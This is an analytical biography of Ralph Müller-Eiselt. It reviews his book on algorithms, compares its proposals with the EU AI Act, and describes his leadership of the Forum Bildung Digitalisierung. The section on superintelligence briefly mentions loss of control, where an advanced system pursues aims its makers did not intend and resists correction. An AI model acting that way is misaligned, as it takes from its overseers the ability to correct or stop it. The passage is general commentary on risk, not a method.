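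The authors nevertheless think that software has huge potential in the courts. Researchers calculated that New York could hold 42 percent fewer people, with no rise in crime, by releasing those at low risk of reoffending. In a trial in Virginia, courts with software detained defendants half as often as courts without it, with no increase in missed trials or in crimes committed before trial. But the opening chapter does not distinguish detention before trial from sentencing. The Virginia result concerns detention, while the judge in Loomis's case was deciding on a punishment. A forecast that is good enough to decide who can go home until the trial may still be a poor reason to lock somebody up for six years.

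The book proposes transparency as the remedy and praises James Vacca, the councillor behind New York's law of December 2017. It says the trend towards openness and regulation "seems unstoppable". The English edition of March 2020 kept those words, although the city's task force had produced only advice four months earlier. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had already upheld Loomis's sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It found that the score had not been decisive, but it required written warnings about the program's limits.

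The book's broader remedy is "augmented intelligence", in which software advises and a person decides. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt prefer this term because "artificial intelligence" suggests a replacement, like an artificial hip. In medicine, according to reframe[Tech], the error rate is lowest when doctor and algorithm work together. But human review protects people only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the software. The judge in Loomis's case made the final decision but could not check how the program had arrived at the score.

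### The proposals and the EU's AI Act

The last part of the book makes proposals, which reframe[Tech] groups under public debate, control, competition and competence. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, addresses many of the same issues. It imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring, school admissions, credit, welfare benefits and certain uses in policing and the courts.

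| Addressed to | Proposal in the book | In the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | Let people recognise, understand and contest algorithmic decisions | Largely, for high-risk systems |
| Lawmakers | Extend existing laws and strengthen existing supervisors, without a separate law on algorithms | Mostly not: the Act is a separate law, though financial supervisors enforce it at banks |
| Lawmakers | Fight monopolies and give competitors access to good data | No; the Digital Markets Act and the Data Act cover parts of this |
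| Companies | Consider social and ethical effects when commissioning, developing or using software | Partly: makers of high-risk systems must manage risks and check their data |
| Public bodies | Build expertise through a state agency for algorithmic competence | No; the Act requires supervisory authorities, not an agency of this kind |
| Citizens | Join the debate and learn to judge whether an algorithmic decision matters to them | Only indirectly, through a public database of high-risk systems |

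The book and the Act are closest on the right to contest a decision. Under the Act, an employer that uses high-risk software to help choose staff must tell applicants it is doing so, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the software's role in the decision. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt also wanted users or independent third parties to be able to verify decisions, but the Act lets the makers of hiring software assess their own compliance.

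The authors advised against a separate law, but the EU adopted one. They wanted to build on bodies that already know their field, such as financial supervisors and drug authorities. This makes sense for banks and medicine, but hiring has no supervisory body as strong, and a general law fills that gap.

The general law has been slow to take effect, though. Its bans and a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties, which matter most for the book's cases, were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It also proposed ending the companies' duty on staff knowledge and having governments and the Commission encourage such training instead.

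COMPAS would probably remain legal in Europe, subject to conditions. The Act bans forecasts that a particular person will commit a crime if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits, but COMPAS also uses earlier convictions. Regulators could demand the maker's documentation, but the formula would not become public, so Vacca's original demand for open source code would fail in Europe too. New York's patrol software would face even fewer obstacles, because the Act's list of high-risk police uses covers forecasts about people but not about places. The runaway patrols the book warns about can arise without any forecast about a person.

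### Superintelligence as science fiction

Dräger and Müller-Eiselt say in the foreword that their concern is "social models", not business models. That is an odd restriction for a book meant to fight monopolies, since companies usually have commercial reasons for keeping a program secret. The list of cases includes no weapons or chatbots. Leaving out chatbots is easy to excuse in 2019, but it dates the book.

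The first chapter opens with Stephen Hawking's remark that AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Hawking also warned that people might lose control of such machines. The chapter then turns immediately to New York's city council. The authors discuss the larger question only in a short passage in the second chapter, under a heading that means roughly "Caricatures of a superintelligence".

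Dräger and Müller-Eiselt define superintelligence as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a human. They call it science fiction for the time being and write that nobody can seriously predict whether it will ever exist. They think machines are currently dangerous less because of their superior power than because of their inadequacy, as when a program mistranslates a sentence or a self-driving car has an accident that a human driver might have avoided. They would rather spend their energy on making existing technology safe and useful to society.

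Their main reason is that AI could not transfer what it had learned to other tasks. They write that a chess computer like Deep Blue would have no chance on a nine-by-nine board and could not tell a cat from a mouse. They cite leading experts who expected this to remain a human strength for the foreseeable future. That expectation was wrong. A single model can now translate, write software, interpret photographs and prove theorems, so the narrowness of AI is no longer a reason to set the question aside. Their case for dealing with present harms still stands because it does not depend on AI being narrow.

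None of the book's seventeen chapters is about loss of control in the stricter sense, where a capable system pursues an aim its makers did not intend and people cannot stop or correct it. The foreword mentions the "threatening omnipotence" of algorithms, but the fear there is that people become victims of calculated probabilities. The book also assumes that algorithms "do what humans tell them to do". That was already doubtful for the learning software in its own examples, such as the program that sends more and more patrols to one district. Concern about advanced AI largely involves the same gap between what people asked for and what a system learned to do, but in machines that are much harder to correct.

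The AI Act goes further than the book on this point. Since August 2025 it has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble lists unintended problems of control among them. Müller-Eiselt and Dräger wrote their passage more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, so it may not reflect Müller-Eiselt's current views.

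## Programme director and head of the Forum Bildung Digitalisierung

Early in 2019, the year his second book appeared, Müller-Eiselt became director of two programmes at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, "Megatrends" and "Digitalisierung und Gemeinwohl" ("Digitalisation and the Common Good"). The Algo.Rules came out in his first months in the post. In 2022, while he was still a director, the foundation started reframe[Tech], the successor to the project "Ethik der Algorithmen".

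A programme director at the Bertelsmann Stiftung seems to spend more time speaking for projects than doing research. Martin Hullin now directs the programme "Digitalisation and the Common Good". The foundation's profile *Martin Hullin* lists his main duties as developing new approaches in Germany and abroad, representing the programme in public and supplying evidence to decision-makers. Hullin came from international data policy and had co-founded the Datasphere Initiative in Paris.

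In June 2023 the Forum Bildung Digitalisierung announced that Müller-Eiselt would become its executive head on 1 November. He started a month earlier, on 1 October, according to the Forum's *Jahresbericht 2024*. He succeeded Jacob Chammon, who had run the Forum since April 2020 and left to head the Deutsche Telekom Stiftung. Senior people from the Siemens, Robert Bosch and Deutsche Telekom foundations steered the selection. Müller-Eiselt's employer, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, belongs to the Forum but was not among them. The Deutscher Bundestag's lobby register entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), still listed him in the post on 3 July 2026.

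### Ten foundations and a ministry

The Forum became an association on 4 September 2017, when Müller-Eiselt was working at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, and started operating the following January. It has its office in Berlin and had 23 employees at the end of 2024. Its ten members are:

- Bertelsmann Stiftung
- Deutsche Telekom Stiftung
- Dieter Schwarz Stiftung
- Dieter von Holtzbrinck Stiftung
- Heraeus Bildungsstiftung
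- Joachim Herz Stiftung
- Robert Bosch Stiftung
- Siemens Stiftung
- Vodafone Stiftung Deutschland
- Wübben Stiftung Bildung

Each foundation sends one senior person to the members' assembly, which decides the Forum's strategy. In 2024 Chammon represented the Deutsche Telekom Stiftung there, so Müller-Eiselt answered in part to his predecessor. Several member foundations are named after technology companies, so the objections to foundations' influence on schools apply to the Forum too.

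The Forum's members paid €1.29 million in fees in 2025, the same as the year before, and its total income was €2.68 million, according to its *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*. Most of the rest came from the federal education ministry, which gave just under €1.2 million for the Kompetenzverbund lernen:digital, a network of about 200 research and development projects on digital teaching and teacher training. The Forum helps to get the projects' results to the state institutes that train teachers. The ministry's grant, nearly 45 percent of the Forum's income, comes from NextGenerationEU, the European Union's temporary recovery fund.

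The Forum also sits on committees and writes expert assessments for the ministry. In March 2024 it moderated a top-level meeting between the state education ministers' conference and the suppliers of educational media. This work requires good relations with officials, companies and schools, which probably makes it hard for the Forum to criticise any of them sharply in public.

Müller-Eiselt is the only person listed as lobbying for the Forum in the Deutscher Bundestag's lobby register. In 2025 this work took up a tenth of a full-time post and cost no more than €10,000. These figures cover only lobbying of the federal parliament and government, while in Germany the sixteen states are responsible for schools. Most of the people the Forum needs to persuade in order to change the school system work in state ministries, state institutes and town halls.

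### The strategy of September 2024

Müller-Eiselt spent his first months talking to the Forum's staff, its members and people in schools, ministries and universities. The team discussed its aims at a retreat in May 2024, and the members unanimously adopted a new strategy that September. He calls it an update rather than a complete change of direction.

The strategy gives the Forum three roles: connecting groups that seldom meet, providing guidance through studies and policy papers, and offering practical solutions that partners can adopt and spread. Müller-Eiselt wanted to keep the first role central and strengthen the second.

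The two priorities are the training of school leaders and cooperation between the authorities that run schools. German law separates "inner" school matters, such as teaching and teachers, which the state usually handles, from "outer" ones, such as buildings and equipment, which usually fall to the municipality. If a school wants every twelve-year-old to work with a tablet, the municipality has to buy and maintain the tablets, while the state has to train the teachers and approve what they teach. Tablets that arrive a year before the training may well go unused for that year.

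In January 2024 the Forum published a paper on this division of labour, and in December it published a practical guide with checklists for written agreements between the two sides. Also in December, about 120 people, most of them from education authorities and schools, attended its first conference on the subject.

The states do not coordinate well with one another either. At a conference that the Forum held with the education ministers in November 2025, two researchers from Flensburg wanted to map how far each state had got with DigCompEdu, a European framework for teachers' digital skills, but they had no information from most states. An official from Bremen worried that every state would now build its own dashboard for school data. The Forum's conference report, *Dimension Digitalisierung*, also describes a success, a chatbot called telli that all sixteen states are introducing together.

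### Training for school heads

The Forum's programme with the widest reach is a course for school heads called "Digital Leadership and the Shaping of School Transformation Processes". Two Forum members, the Dieter Schwarz Stiftung and the Wübben Stiftung Bildung, are partners in the course. School heads attend with their leadership teams, partly in person and partly online, and work out a plan for their own school.

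The Forum mostly teaches people who are responsible for courses in their states, who then adapt the material and run it themselves. A free licence lets anyone use and change the concept. The first round began in April 2023, before Müller-Eiselt arrived. Twenty people took part in the second, which began in April 2024. By the end of that year, people from every state except Hesse, whose participant fell ill, had attended, and eleven states had started their own courses. Most of these states changed something, such as the title, length or methods. Rhineland-Palatinate, for example, runs a version that its state institute adapted to local needs, according to Deutscher Bildungsserver's *Digital Leadership*.

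This is a good result for a small association, and it owes a lot to Chammon's time and to Bianca Ely, who leads this field of work. Müller-Eiselt kept the course going and made school leaders a priority of the new strategy. But the figure of eleven states counts education authorities and gives little indication of how many heads changed anything at their schools.

The Forum's stated aim is to improve pupils' learning. A team under Nina Bremm at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg has been studying the course since the end of 2023, with additional funding from the Bertelsmann Stiftung. The team is looking at how the idea spreads, what the state officials want from it and how school heads who took the course responded to it. Even if the heads were very satisfied, that would not prove that pupils learn more.

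### ICILS 2023 and the digital divide

Müller-Eiselt's main concern since he took over has been the digital divide. The Forum's April 2024 conference, with more than 700 participants, had the motto "Mind the Gap". In his foreword to the annual report, he wrote that the Forum's vision of a school system in which all children can take an active part in a digital society had not come true that year ("Weit gefehlt!", or "Far from it!").

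As evidence, he cited ICILS 2023, the International Computer and Information Literacy Study, which tests eighth-graders. It found that the digital skills of pupils in Germany had declined and that the divide between pupils remained large. Birgit Eickelmann of Paderborn University, who leads the German research centre for the study, told the November 2025 conference that the decline was statistically significant. Skills had declined even though young people were spending more and more time on digital devices. She warned that the divide could grow if schools did not reach all pupils.

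The decline is good evidence that people do not learn to use computers well just by using them a lot. It is much weaker evidence for any particular remedy. Someone who wants fewer screens in schools could cite the same figures, since screen time rose while skills fell. Müller-Eiselt wants schools to teach these skills deliberately. He had already argued for this in February 2024 in "Digital skills are basic skills too", a guest article for the education briefing Bildung.Table. Eickelmann agrees with him. She thinks a smartphone ban is inadequate and that focusing on reading, writing and arithmetic is far too limited.

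Eickelmann also led the *Navigator Bildung Digitalisierung*, a review of research on digital change in German schools that the Forum commissioned in 2023 and published in August 2024. She and three other professors sorted the field into 21 topics and noted where studies were missing. The Forum therefore relies heavily on one researcher for its understanding of the problem, though ICILS is an international test that does not depend on her judgement alone.

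Drawing on the review, Müller-Eiselt wrote that Germany was slow to apply what it knew about digital schooling and also did not know enough. He is probably right, though the conclusion is a little awkward for him because he had announced a revolution in 2015 on thin evidence.

At the November 2025 conference he said the divide urgently had to be overcome, and he named three other priorities: training at every level of the system, cooperation between authorities, and the tension between individual and shared learning. Sebastian Becker-Genschow, a professor of digital education in Cologne, told the same conference that AI could help close the divide, provided that all young people had free access to the best language models and schools taught them how to use AI for their own learning.

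Those conditions are hard to meet. Schools can give every pupil the same chatbot, such as telli, but some families will still pay for a better one at home. Even with equal access, a pupil who asks for an explanation of an equation will learn more than one who asks for the answer and copies it. If pupils with educated parents are more likely to ask for explanations, free access by itself could widen the gap.

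### AI and digital sovereignty

Müller-Eiselt wants schools to treat AI as "part of the solution" while dealing with the risks of digital technology, such as hate speech, disinformation and the digital divide. He also wants pupils and European makers of educational technology to have more say in education policy. He hopes this will promote "digital sovereignty" throughout the school system.

Digital sovereignty was the theme of the Forum's September 2025 conference in Berlin, its largest so far, with more than 1,000 participants. The speakers included the federal education minister, Karin Prien. Müller-Eiselt said there that digital sovereignty was "more than a buzzword" and decisive for the success of digital change in schools, according to Forum Bildung Digitalisierung's *Konferenz Bildung Digitalisierung 2025 setzt Zeichen für ein digital souveränes Schulsystem* (2025).

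The Forum defined digital sovereignty in its paper for the conference, *Digitale Souveränität im Schulsystem* (2025), which is the association's position and not a personal statement by its head. It borrowed the definition from a German research centre on public IT, which describes digital sovereignty as the ability of people and institutions to play their part in the digital world independently and securely. This means that a pupil can judge digital media as well as use them, and that an education ministry can change supplier or insist on conditions. The Forum does not want complete independence, which it considers unrealistic.

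It makes ten recommendations. Because about 80 percent of Europe's digital infrastructure comes from outside the continent, it recommends open-source software, open AI systems for education and closer work with European suppliers. Only 11 percent of German schools employ an IT specialist, according to a survey for the Deutsche Telekom Stiftung, so teachers often install and maintain the equipment themselves. The Forum wants schools to hire such specialists, along with specially trained teachers who help their colleagues use technology in lessons.

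The call for European suppliers would suit Deutsche Telekom, whose foundation is a member of the Forum, but the Forum also asks for public and non-profit products. European software is not automatically better for pupils, which is a harder problem. If a ministry must choose between a mediocre European program and a good American one, the paper's definition allows an informed compromise but gives no rule for reaching one. The Forum makes such compromises itself. It stopped posting on X in June 2024 because of what it saw as anti-democratic tendencies there, but kept its accounts on LinkedIn and Instagram and streamed the sovereignty conference on YouTube.

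The Forum has tried to give pupils more of a voice through its Generation BD project. In 2024 fifteen pupils aged 15 to 19, from eight states, drew up demands for the school of the future and discussed them with politicians. They had applied after seeing a call through channels such as the Forum's newsletter or pupils' councils. Young people who answer such calls are unlikely to be those disadvantaged by the digital divide.

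### Whether or how

In the annual report, Müller-Eiselt said that the debate had moved in recent years from whether schools should go digital to how. He and Dräger had written much the same in 2018. This is true of computers in general, since hardly anyone in German education policy wants schools without them, but whether schools should use AI is still open. In November 2024 Müller-Eiselt discussed the use of AI in schools on "Streitkultur", a debate programme on the public radio station Deutschlandfunk.

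In *AI Tools in the Classroom?*, a radio commentary the following September, the AI theorist Rainer Mühlhoff (2025) criticised programs that grade pupils' work or give them automatic feedback, and called the hopes for them overblown. His criticism bears directly on the Forum's plans, though it was not aimed at Müller-Eiselt in particular. In its paper on sovereignty, the Forum Bildung Digitalisierung counts on real-time feedback to help pupils direct their own learning, with the teacher as an adviser. This can work only if the feedback is correct, and the pupils who need it most are the least likely to notice when it is wrong.
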